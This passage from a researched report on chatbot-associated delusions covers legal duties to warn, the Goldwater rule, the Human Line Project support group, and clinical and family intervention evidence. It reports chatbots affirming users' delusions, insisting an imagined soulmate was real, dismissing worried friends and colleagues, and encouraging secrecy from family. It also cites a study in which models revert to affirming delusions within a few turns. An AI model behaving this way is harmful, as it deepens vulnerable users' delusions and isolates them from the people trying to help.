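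With this wording, a state can show that a chatbot confirmed a fantasy without having to settle the difficult question of whether the user was ill. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) explains that the attorneys general consider such outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and believe that existing state laws apply. These laws include duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. The letter also asked companies to notify users exposed to harmful outputs, much as companies do after a data breach, but it did not ask them to notify anyone else. The letter did not create a new law, but the attorneys general backed its demands with the threat of prosecution.

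### Should companies have a duty to warn?

The legal duty to warn comes mostly from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

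A chatbot company may have the same kind of knowledge. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting, and Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she told nobody else. Supporters of a legal duty argue that a company that profits from intimate conversations should accept some of a confidant's responsibilities. Without one, a company has reasons to stay quiet, since warnings cost money and may drive users away.

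But the *Tarasoff* ruling rests on the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge danger and sees a few dozen people, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and has examined none of them. The duty established in *Tarasoff* also concerns violence against others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not warned a couple that their daughter was suicidal. A duty to tell a family about a delusion that threatens nobody would go well beyond both cases.

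Another objection is that, because delusions are rare, even an accurate test applied to every user would mostly flag people who are well. A company that could be sued for missing a case, but not for a needless alert, would be tempted to send an alert for every person flagged. Users who feared an alert might stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to an unmonitored one. There is some evidence of such an effect among therapists' patients. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states over time and found that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats by patients were associated with about 5% more homicides, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided those who seemed dangerous. The comparison can't establish the reason, and chatbot users may behave differently.

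A duty to respond to warnings seems easier to defend than a duty to screen everyone. When a named person sends a specific warning about a user, the company could be required to look at the account, consider whether someone is in danger and reply. This would affect far fewer people, and those users would be more likely to have a real problem. The company could still protect the user's privacy by revealing nothing about the chats in its reply. It would need to guard against malicious reports, as Reddit's experience with its crisis message shows. Anthropic's method of studying conversations in anonymous groups protects privacy better than any of these schemes, but the anonymity also prevents it from helping a particular user.

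### Diagnosing strangers in public

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said that he was not, and some offered diagnoses such as paranoia, although they had never examined him. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which allows psychiatrists to discuss mental illness in general but makes it unethical for them to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined that person and been authorised to speak.

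The rule binds only the association's members, so it did not apply to the technology executives who commented on Geoff Lewis's posts. The reasons for it still apply to them. Public posts show only what a person chose to share, a performance can look like an illness, and the person can't easily disprove a label. A stranger who writes "this is psychosis" under a post hasn't asked about sleep, drugs or family history, as a psychiatrist could before reaching a conclusion, and the comment may turn up in searches for the person's name years later.

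Some psychiatrists think the rule is too strict. They argue that hours of recorded behaviour may reveal more than an interview, in which people can conceal symptoms. They also argue that staying silent can be wrong when a public figure is dangerous. The first argument has some force for people who post hundreds of pages of chatbot conversation. But the chatbot wrote part of those pages, so a clinician would have to separate the user's beliefs from the chatbot's text.

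A stranger can express concern without making a diagnosis. For example, the message "You have posted every hour since Tuesday, and I'm worried about you" describes behavior that anyone can check and allows for an innocent explanation. Sending it privately also reduces the harm if the posts turn out to be fiction.

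## Whether intervention by other people helps

Noticing that someone is in a delusional spiral does not get them out of it. Stein-Erik Soelberg's school friend noticed and lost the friendship. Alex Taylor's father called for help, and the response ended in his son's death. No published study seems to have compared people whose friends or relatives intervened with similar people whose friends and relatives did not. The evidence comes from a support group's account of its own work, the memories of people who recovered, and trials of related methods in schizophrenia and other psychotic illnesses.

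### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a house-painting business owner in Quebec, started the Human Line Project in spring 2025 because of what had happened to his uncle, an accountant in his fifties. The uncle believed that an AI companion he called AlisS could love him, and he had cut off most of the family. Brisson's mother called the police, who took the uncle to a psychiatric hospital. He kept talking to AlisS there, and it told him, "I will never leave you," according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

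Brisson found little help for relatives, so he looked on Reddit for people with similar stories. NPR reports that he wrote to about 25 of them in the first week and got about ten replies, which described six deaths or hospital admissions. He and others started a small group chat, which later moved to Discord, a platform for private online communities. The group's founders included Allan Brooks and a man who goes by Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with what she believed were spirits inside ChatGPT.

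The group grew from about two dozen active members in July 2025 to nearly 200 by the end of the year, according to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. In 2026, CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* put the total at over 300, including users and relatives, and The Hustle put it at about 400. The Hustle also reports that the group holds four video meetings a week and that about 20 people attend, so most members evidently take part only in writing or not at all.

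At first the group was easy to join. Some people who were still in a spiral posted long, often machine-written accounts of their beliefs and argued with anyone who doubted them. AI enthusiasts also came to provoke members. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call. The calls protect members but probably also keep out some of the people most convinced of their beliefs.

New members write an introduction and read everyone else's. The similarities can startle someone who thought a chatbot had chosen them alone. In The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025), a man who had joined recently said that others were doing what he had done six months earlier, and that it frightened him. Some people attend meetings with their camera off and only listen. When someone goes back to the chatbot, the moderators write to say they are welcome to return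 to the group, and Brooks says they often come back within a week or ten days. Members are online at all hours, so a person who wants to open the chatbot at night can write to another member instead.

Users and relatives have separate channels because they tend to need different things. People who have just come out of a spiral often want to talk through what they believed, and some still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which is hard to hear for someone whose wife has left over the same belief. Most of the server is open to everyone, and both groups join one weekly call. Dex learned from the users how important and well understood a spiral can make a person feel, and he wondered whether he had failed to make his wife feel that way. James, the technology worker who bought a computer to free ChatGPT, says that hearing from relatives shows users where they might have ended up.

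The group can also help a relative when the user has not changed. Dupré describes a mother who flew to her son's home after he became dependent on methamphetamine and ChatGPT. On some nights, while he screamed in the basement, she sat at the top of the stairs and exchanged messages with Dex.

There is much less evidence that the group ends spirals. Moderators told Dupré that they had helped several users avoid an imminent breakdown, but there are no published figures for how many people they tried to reach, how many recovered or how many relapsed. Brisson and Brooks say they succeed most often with people who have already begun to doubt. Some of those people would have recovered without the group, so even a high success rate would be hard to interpret without a comparison. Brooks gets about as many emails from people who insist that they were never deluded as from people who have started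 to see the problem.

The group also works with lawyers who are suing chatbot companies, and Brooks is its first employee and a plaintiff against OpenAI. These ties are no reason to disbelieve its members, but researchers with no stake in the lawsuits should measure its results. They could ask everyone who applies the same questions three months later, including those who never join.

### How four members' spirals ended

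Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, told CBS News that ChatGPT had promised her a meeting with her soulmate, a woman called Aven. Small often asked whether Aven was real, and the chatbot insisted that Aven "wakes up in the morning and brushes her teeth like anyone else". Small waited for her on a beach in April 2025, but nobody came. About a month later, she drove an hour and a half to a bookshop for a second meeting. When Aven did not appear there either, the spiral ended.

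Brooks began to doubt his discovery when the authorities he had warned did not reply, before Google's Gemini rejected it. Chad Nicholls and James each recognised themselves in news coverage of Brooks. By then, the therapy chatbot Nicholls was building had failed every time he tested it.

No friend or relative talked the person out of the belief in any of these accounts. Each person instead ran into something outside the conversation that did not fit the belief, such as an empty bookshop or a stranger with the same story. But all four now moderate the support group, and reporters chose to interview them. Someone whose relative changed their mind in the first week would have had little reason to join the group, so these cases can't show how often relatives succeed.

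Brooks told Dupré that a claimed scientific breakthrough can sometimes be proved wrong, while a spiritual belief or a conspiracy theory is much harder to challenge. A friend might therefore help by agreeing in advance with the user on a test, such as showing the theory to a named specialist. Small's first disappointment shows that one failed test may not be enough to end the belief.

The end of a spiral can be dangerous too. Brooks told NPR that he felt deep shame and had suicidal thoughts when he realised none of it was true. Brisson's uncle understands that AlisS was not sentient but still feels an emptiness. Studies of schizophrenia have found that people with more insight into their illness tend to be somewhat more depressed. A friend who succeeds in changing someone's mind should therefore keep calling for some weeks afterwards.

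### What clinicians advise

404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* begins with two friends, whom it calls David and Michael. Michael had asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project, and David offered to look. Most of the code did not run, and the rest did nothing. Michael then sent him thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations that alternated between broken code and thoughts on spirituality and quantum physics. He believed he had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics.

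David was unusually well placed to help because Michael had asked for his opinion, and David could test the code and had Michael's conversations with ChatGPT. The two had talked about religion and the nature of the world for years, so David could tell that this was different. He said it felt like talking to a member of a cult. He asked how Michael knew that ChatGPT wasn't lying, and they had an interesting conversation about it. But David didn't know what to call what he was seeing, and he had no guide to what he should do next.

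In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist who studies AI-associated delusions, suggests that relatives avoid judging the person or challenging the belief directly, because this can make the person defensive and distrustful. He also advises against endorsing the belief and suggests encouraging breaks from the chatbot.

A more detailed method is LEAP, which stands for Listen, Empathize, Agree, Partner. Some of the Human Line Project's supporters use it. The psychologist Xavier Amador developed it after spending seven years trying to convince his brother Henry, who had schizophrenia, that he was ill. Amador, in *How to Help Someone Come to Terms with their Illness*, describes an approach that runs roughly as follows:

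1. Listen to what the person believes and wants, without correcting it.
2. Look for a feeling to empathise with, such as fear or excitement.
3. Ask permission before making a suggestion.
4. Apologise in case the suggestion is upsetting, admit that you could be wrong, and agree to disagree about the belief.
5. Work together on something the person is willing to do.

Amador aims to change what the person does, without expecting them to accept that they are ill. A patient may take medication while still thinking it unnecessary. Similarly, David could have admitted to Michael that he might be wrong about the physics, but asked him to sleep properly and stay off ChatGPT for the weekend. Michael could have agreed without giving up his theory.

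Amador says that LEAP usually takes one to six months to get someone into treatment, and sometimes years, which is far too long for a person who has not slept for five nights. Whatever method they use, friends can ask early how much the person is sleeping and eating, whether they feel in danger from anyone, and whether they have thought about suicide. Research has not found that asking about suicide makes it more likely. It also helps to ask about drugs and medication. Clinicians quoted in CU Anschutz's *Can AI cause psychosis* try to reduce heavy cannabis use in people who are becoming paranoid, and to strengthen their contact with other people.

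It is an emergency if the person talks of suicide or of hurting someone, can no longer look after themselves, or is becoming agitated and confused after days without sleep. Someone with a fever or sudden confusion needs a medical examination, because the cause may be physical. In these cases a relative should call for help, even if doing so damages the trust they have been trying to build.

The advice against arguing is plausible, but nobody has tested it on chatbot users, and some evidence counts against it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that presented counter-evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. The participants were not psychiatric patients, and arguing with a chatbot does not put a friendship at risk. But counter-evidence might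 also persuade a chatbot user whose belief is not yet fixed. David's question about whether ChatGPT was lying was a mild challenge of this kind, and it did not end the conversation.

### Evidence from ordinary psychosis care

Involving the family helps people with schizophrenia. In a typical programme, a professional meets the relatives, and often the patient, over several months to explain the illness and practise communication and problem-solving. *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia* summarises randomised trials that compared such programmes with standard care.

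| Outcome | Effect size after treatment | Effect size a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer relapses | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Fewer hospital readmissions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Milder symptoms | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Better social functioning | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Programmes of 12 or more sessions did better than shorter ones. *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia* cites an analysis in which plain education about the illness prevented relapse better than more complex programmes. People in the early stages of psychosis are probably more like chatbot users in a first crisis. Results for this group had been inconsistent when Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?*

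*A systematic review of the international published literature*, which covers long-term mental health care, notes that programmes work better when they include the patient than when only relatives attend. But if a son thinks nothing is wrong, his mother usually has to attend without him. The same review cites advice that a crisis is the best time to engage a family, and many relatives of chatbot users first look for help during one.

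The evidence for LEAP itself is much weaker. Amador says research and his own experience show it working "far more often than not", but *When Patients Don't Know They Are Ill* (2026) notes that he directs the LEAP Institute, which offers the training. One study randomly assigned 48 clinicians to LEAP training or a control group, but its main purpose was to see how faithfully they used the method.

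*Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* (Tsisar, Zentner and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 carers in Edmonton, Canada, for two years after a nine-week course. Four of the nine sessions taught skills, including LEAP. The carers' sense of burden did not change significantly over the whole period (p = 0.168). A separate comparison with the starting level found a drop at six months (p = 0.032), but no significant difference at one or two years. The study had no control group, and the young adults they cared for had all been in a psychiatric hospital within the previous year, so some families would have found life easier with time anyway. The study also did not measure whether the young adults got better.

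A related method, motivational interviewing, helps people find their own reasons to change. In *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis*, 31 carers of people with untreated or under-treated psychosis signed up for four one-hour lessons, and 94% completed at least three. This shows that relatives will take such a course, but it doesn't show that the course gets anyone into treatment. *Effects of motivational interviewing-based adherence therapy for schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a randomised trial of a therapy based on the method, reported improvements in patients' symptoms, functioning and use of medication. However, six trained psychiatric nurses delivered that therapy under supervision. A relative is more likely to have read an article or attended a LEAP workshop, which lasts two to four hours according to *Listen, Empathize, Agree & Partner (LEAP) Training*, a page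 from Georgia's mental health department.

There is better evidence that reaching people early matters. Oliver Howes and colleagues (2021) combined earlier reviews and found that people whose psychosis had gone untreated for longer had worse symptoms later. They estimated that symptoms at follow-up were more than 20% more severe after four weeks without treatment than after one. This does not prove that the delay made symptoms worse, because an illness that begins slowly may go unnoticed for longer and also have a worse outlook.

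A Norwegian project came closer to testing cause and effect. It taught the public, schools and family doctors in one area to recognise early psychosis, and set up teams that anyone could call. Wenche ten Velden Hegelstad and colleagues (2012) found that about 31% of patients from that area had recovered ten years later, compared with 15% in areas without the campaign. The areas weren't assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways, but this is the nearest thing to evidence that patients do better when ordinary people notice psychosis sooner.

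These findings apply best to chatbot users who have a psychotic illness or mania. Many of the patients Bergson and colleagues found were in a first psychotic episode, for which the case for early treatment is strong. The findings apply less well to someone like Brooks, who had no psychiatric history and recovered after one sceptical answer from another chatbot. The family programmes mostly aim to prevent a relapse in someone with a diagnosis, whereas the relative of a chatbot user usually wants to end an undiagnosed first crisis. The trials also did not involve patients who could return to an agreeing chatbot after every family conversation.

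### When the chatbot answers the friend

In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot explained away a friend's objections. Similarly, when Brooks's colleagues grew concerned, ChatGPT told him that other people did not understand how close he was to greatness, according to The Hustle. In other cases, chatbots have encouraged secrecy, as ChatGPT did with the Danish student and James. A friend may speak to the user for an hour a week, and the chatbot is available the rest of the time and can reinterpret whatever the friend said.

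Some users also use the chatbot to work out whether they are in trouble. One of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed had tried to get its help analysing the spiral. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested something similar in November 2026 with simulated users and several recent models. When he told a model to be honest, or to assess its own part in the conversation, it challenged the delusion but was affirming it again within a few turns. The same models correctly criticised the same claims when he presented the claims on their own.

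Luthra ran most of these tests on one small model, and a simulated user cannot recover. Still, the result suggests that a relative should not count on the existing conversation to correct itself. If the user is willing to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, it is better to ask in a new conversation with no memory of the old one. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, told CBS News that resetting a chatbot's memory makes its replies less personal and can reduce the risk of attachment. A friend may also do better to raise concerns in person, because the user can easily paste a long written message into the chat and ask what is wrong with it.

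### Groups that share the belief

Other people can also make things worse by agreeing with the user. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, discuss the online "spiral" communities, whose members share a vocabulary and posting style and increasingly validate one another. A user who finds such a group loses one of the few remaining signs that something is wrong, which is that nobody else shares their beliefs.

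Pollak and colleagues compare this with how religious communities make an unseen being feel real. In some charismatic churches, people practise for months before they experience a voice in their minds as God's. At first they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, so a user can build an elaborate private world much faster. Other church members are usually present during the months of practice and may notice if someone is becoming unwell. The chatbot user goes through the change alone and may join a group only once the belief is fully formed. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has compared people who joined a spiral group with similar people who did not.

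Not all groups for people with AI companions work this way. The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members in 2025, bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, on the grounds that it derails the forum. It also requires posts to be at least 95% human-written outside certain threads. These rules exclude much of what spiral groups share. One member regularly asks her companion about the code and probability behind its answers, and says this keeps her grounded without weakening her feelings for it.

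The Human Line Project faces a milder version of the same risk. Its members share the explanation that the chatbot caused the harm, and some may accept it too readily and overlook bipolar disorder or drug use. However, the moderators tell members that the group is no substitute for professional care.

### Mockery and secrecy

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 of the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Many members hid the relationship from family and friends because of the stigma, and only 4.1% described a human partner who knew. One member wished other people could see the companion "the way I do".

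Hostile outsiders seem to have pushed some members closer to the chatbot. A stranger wrote to one member, who wanted to marry an AI companion, and asked if the member was insane. The member laughed about the message with the chatbot and turned it into a celebratory picture. The member saw the insult as something the couple had faced together. A relative who ridicules the chatbot could have the same effect, and may not hear about the chatbot again.

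Concern can also be misplaced. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used an AI model to classify popular posts on a supportive forum, and found that 25.4% reported a clear overall benefit and 3.0% an overall harm. Emotional dependence appeared in 9.5% of posts, some loss of touch with reality in 4.6%, and avoidance of human relationships in 4.3%. Such posts probably understate the harm, and a second AI model agreed with the classifications only moderately. Even so, a parent who treats every AI relationship as a breakdown will often be wrong, and the child may confide less afterwards.

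Publicity has mixed effects. Brooks's story helped James and Nicholls, but he chose to tell it after he had recovered. People whose posts are mocked while they still hold their beliefs have not chosen that attention. Ridicule may confirm a belief in persecution, and it adds to the shame they will face if they stop believing. Brisson told Dupré that people find it hard to admit that something has manipulated them. A large audience presumably makes this harder.

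### Plans made while the user is well

A person who has already had one harmful episode with a chatbot could decide in advance what a friend should do if another begins. One possible model is the written safety plan that clinicians use with people at risk of suicide, which lists the person's own warning signs, things that help, and whom to call. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) found that patients who made a safety plan in US veterans' emergency departments and then received follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months than patients at comparable hospitals. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the calls may have mattered as much as the plan.

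A joint crisis plan is closer to what a chatbot user would need. Someone with a psychotic illness writes it with their clinicians, often with a friend or relative present, and states what care they want if they become unwell. The trials disagree about whether such plans prevent admission to hospital against the person's will:

| Trial | People | Admitted against their will, with a plan | Without a plan |
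|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Henderson and colleagues, England (2004) | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Graham Thornicroft and colleagues, England (2013) | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Aurélie Tinland and colleagues, France (2022) | 394 | 27% | 40% |

In the large English trial, many clinicians did not take the planning seriously, which may explain the weak result. In the French trial, people who had themselves had a mental illness helped patients write the plans. People who have come out of a spiral with a chatbot could perhaps do the same for other chatbot users.

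Enlisting a helper in advance can also change people's daily behaviour. *Lay health supporters aided by mobile text messaging to improve adherence* reports a randomised trial with 278 people with schizophrenia in rural China. Those who had a lay supporter and text-message reminders took 61% of their medication, compared with 48% in the control group. Researchers counted the pills on unannounced visits rather than relying on what patients said. But reminding someone to take a pill is simpler than persuading them to stop talking to a chatbot they love.

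A chatbot user could write a short plan saying that if they sleep under five hours for three nights, or say that a chatbot has given them a mission, their sister may ask to read the latest conversation. They could also agree to stop using the chatbot for a week and see a named doctor. The sister would not have to prove that the user's belief was false, because the user would have chosen the signs that put the plan into effect. Unlike Trusted Contact, the plan would not require OpenAI to detect anything, and it could cover a user who has a delusion but no suicidal thoughts.

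Such a plan would suit people at risk of a second episode, like the patient Pierre and colleagues described. It could also reach some people before a first episode, since most of the patients Bergson and colleagues identified had already been in mental health care. Like an optional alert, it offers little to people with no psychiatric history. Once a spiral has begun, the user may also refuse to follow the plan, or ask the chatbot whether to follow it. The sister could then remind the user that the plan was their own idea, but she would have no more power to enforce it than any other relative.
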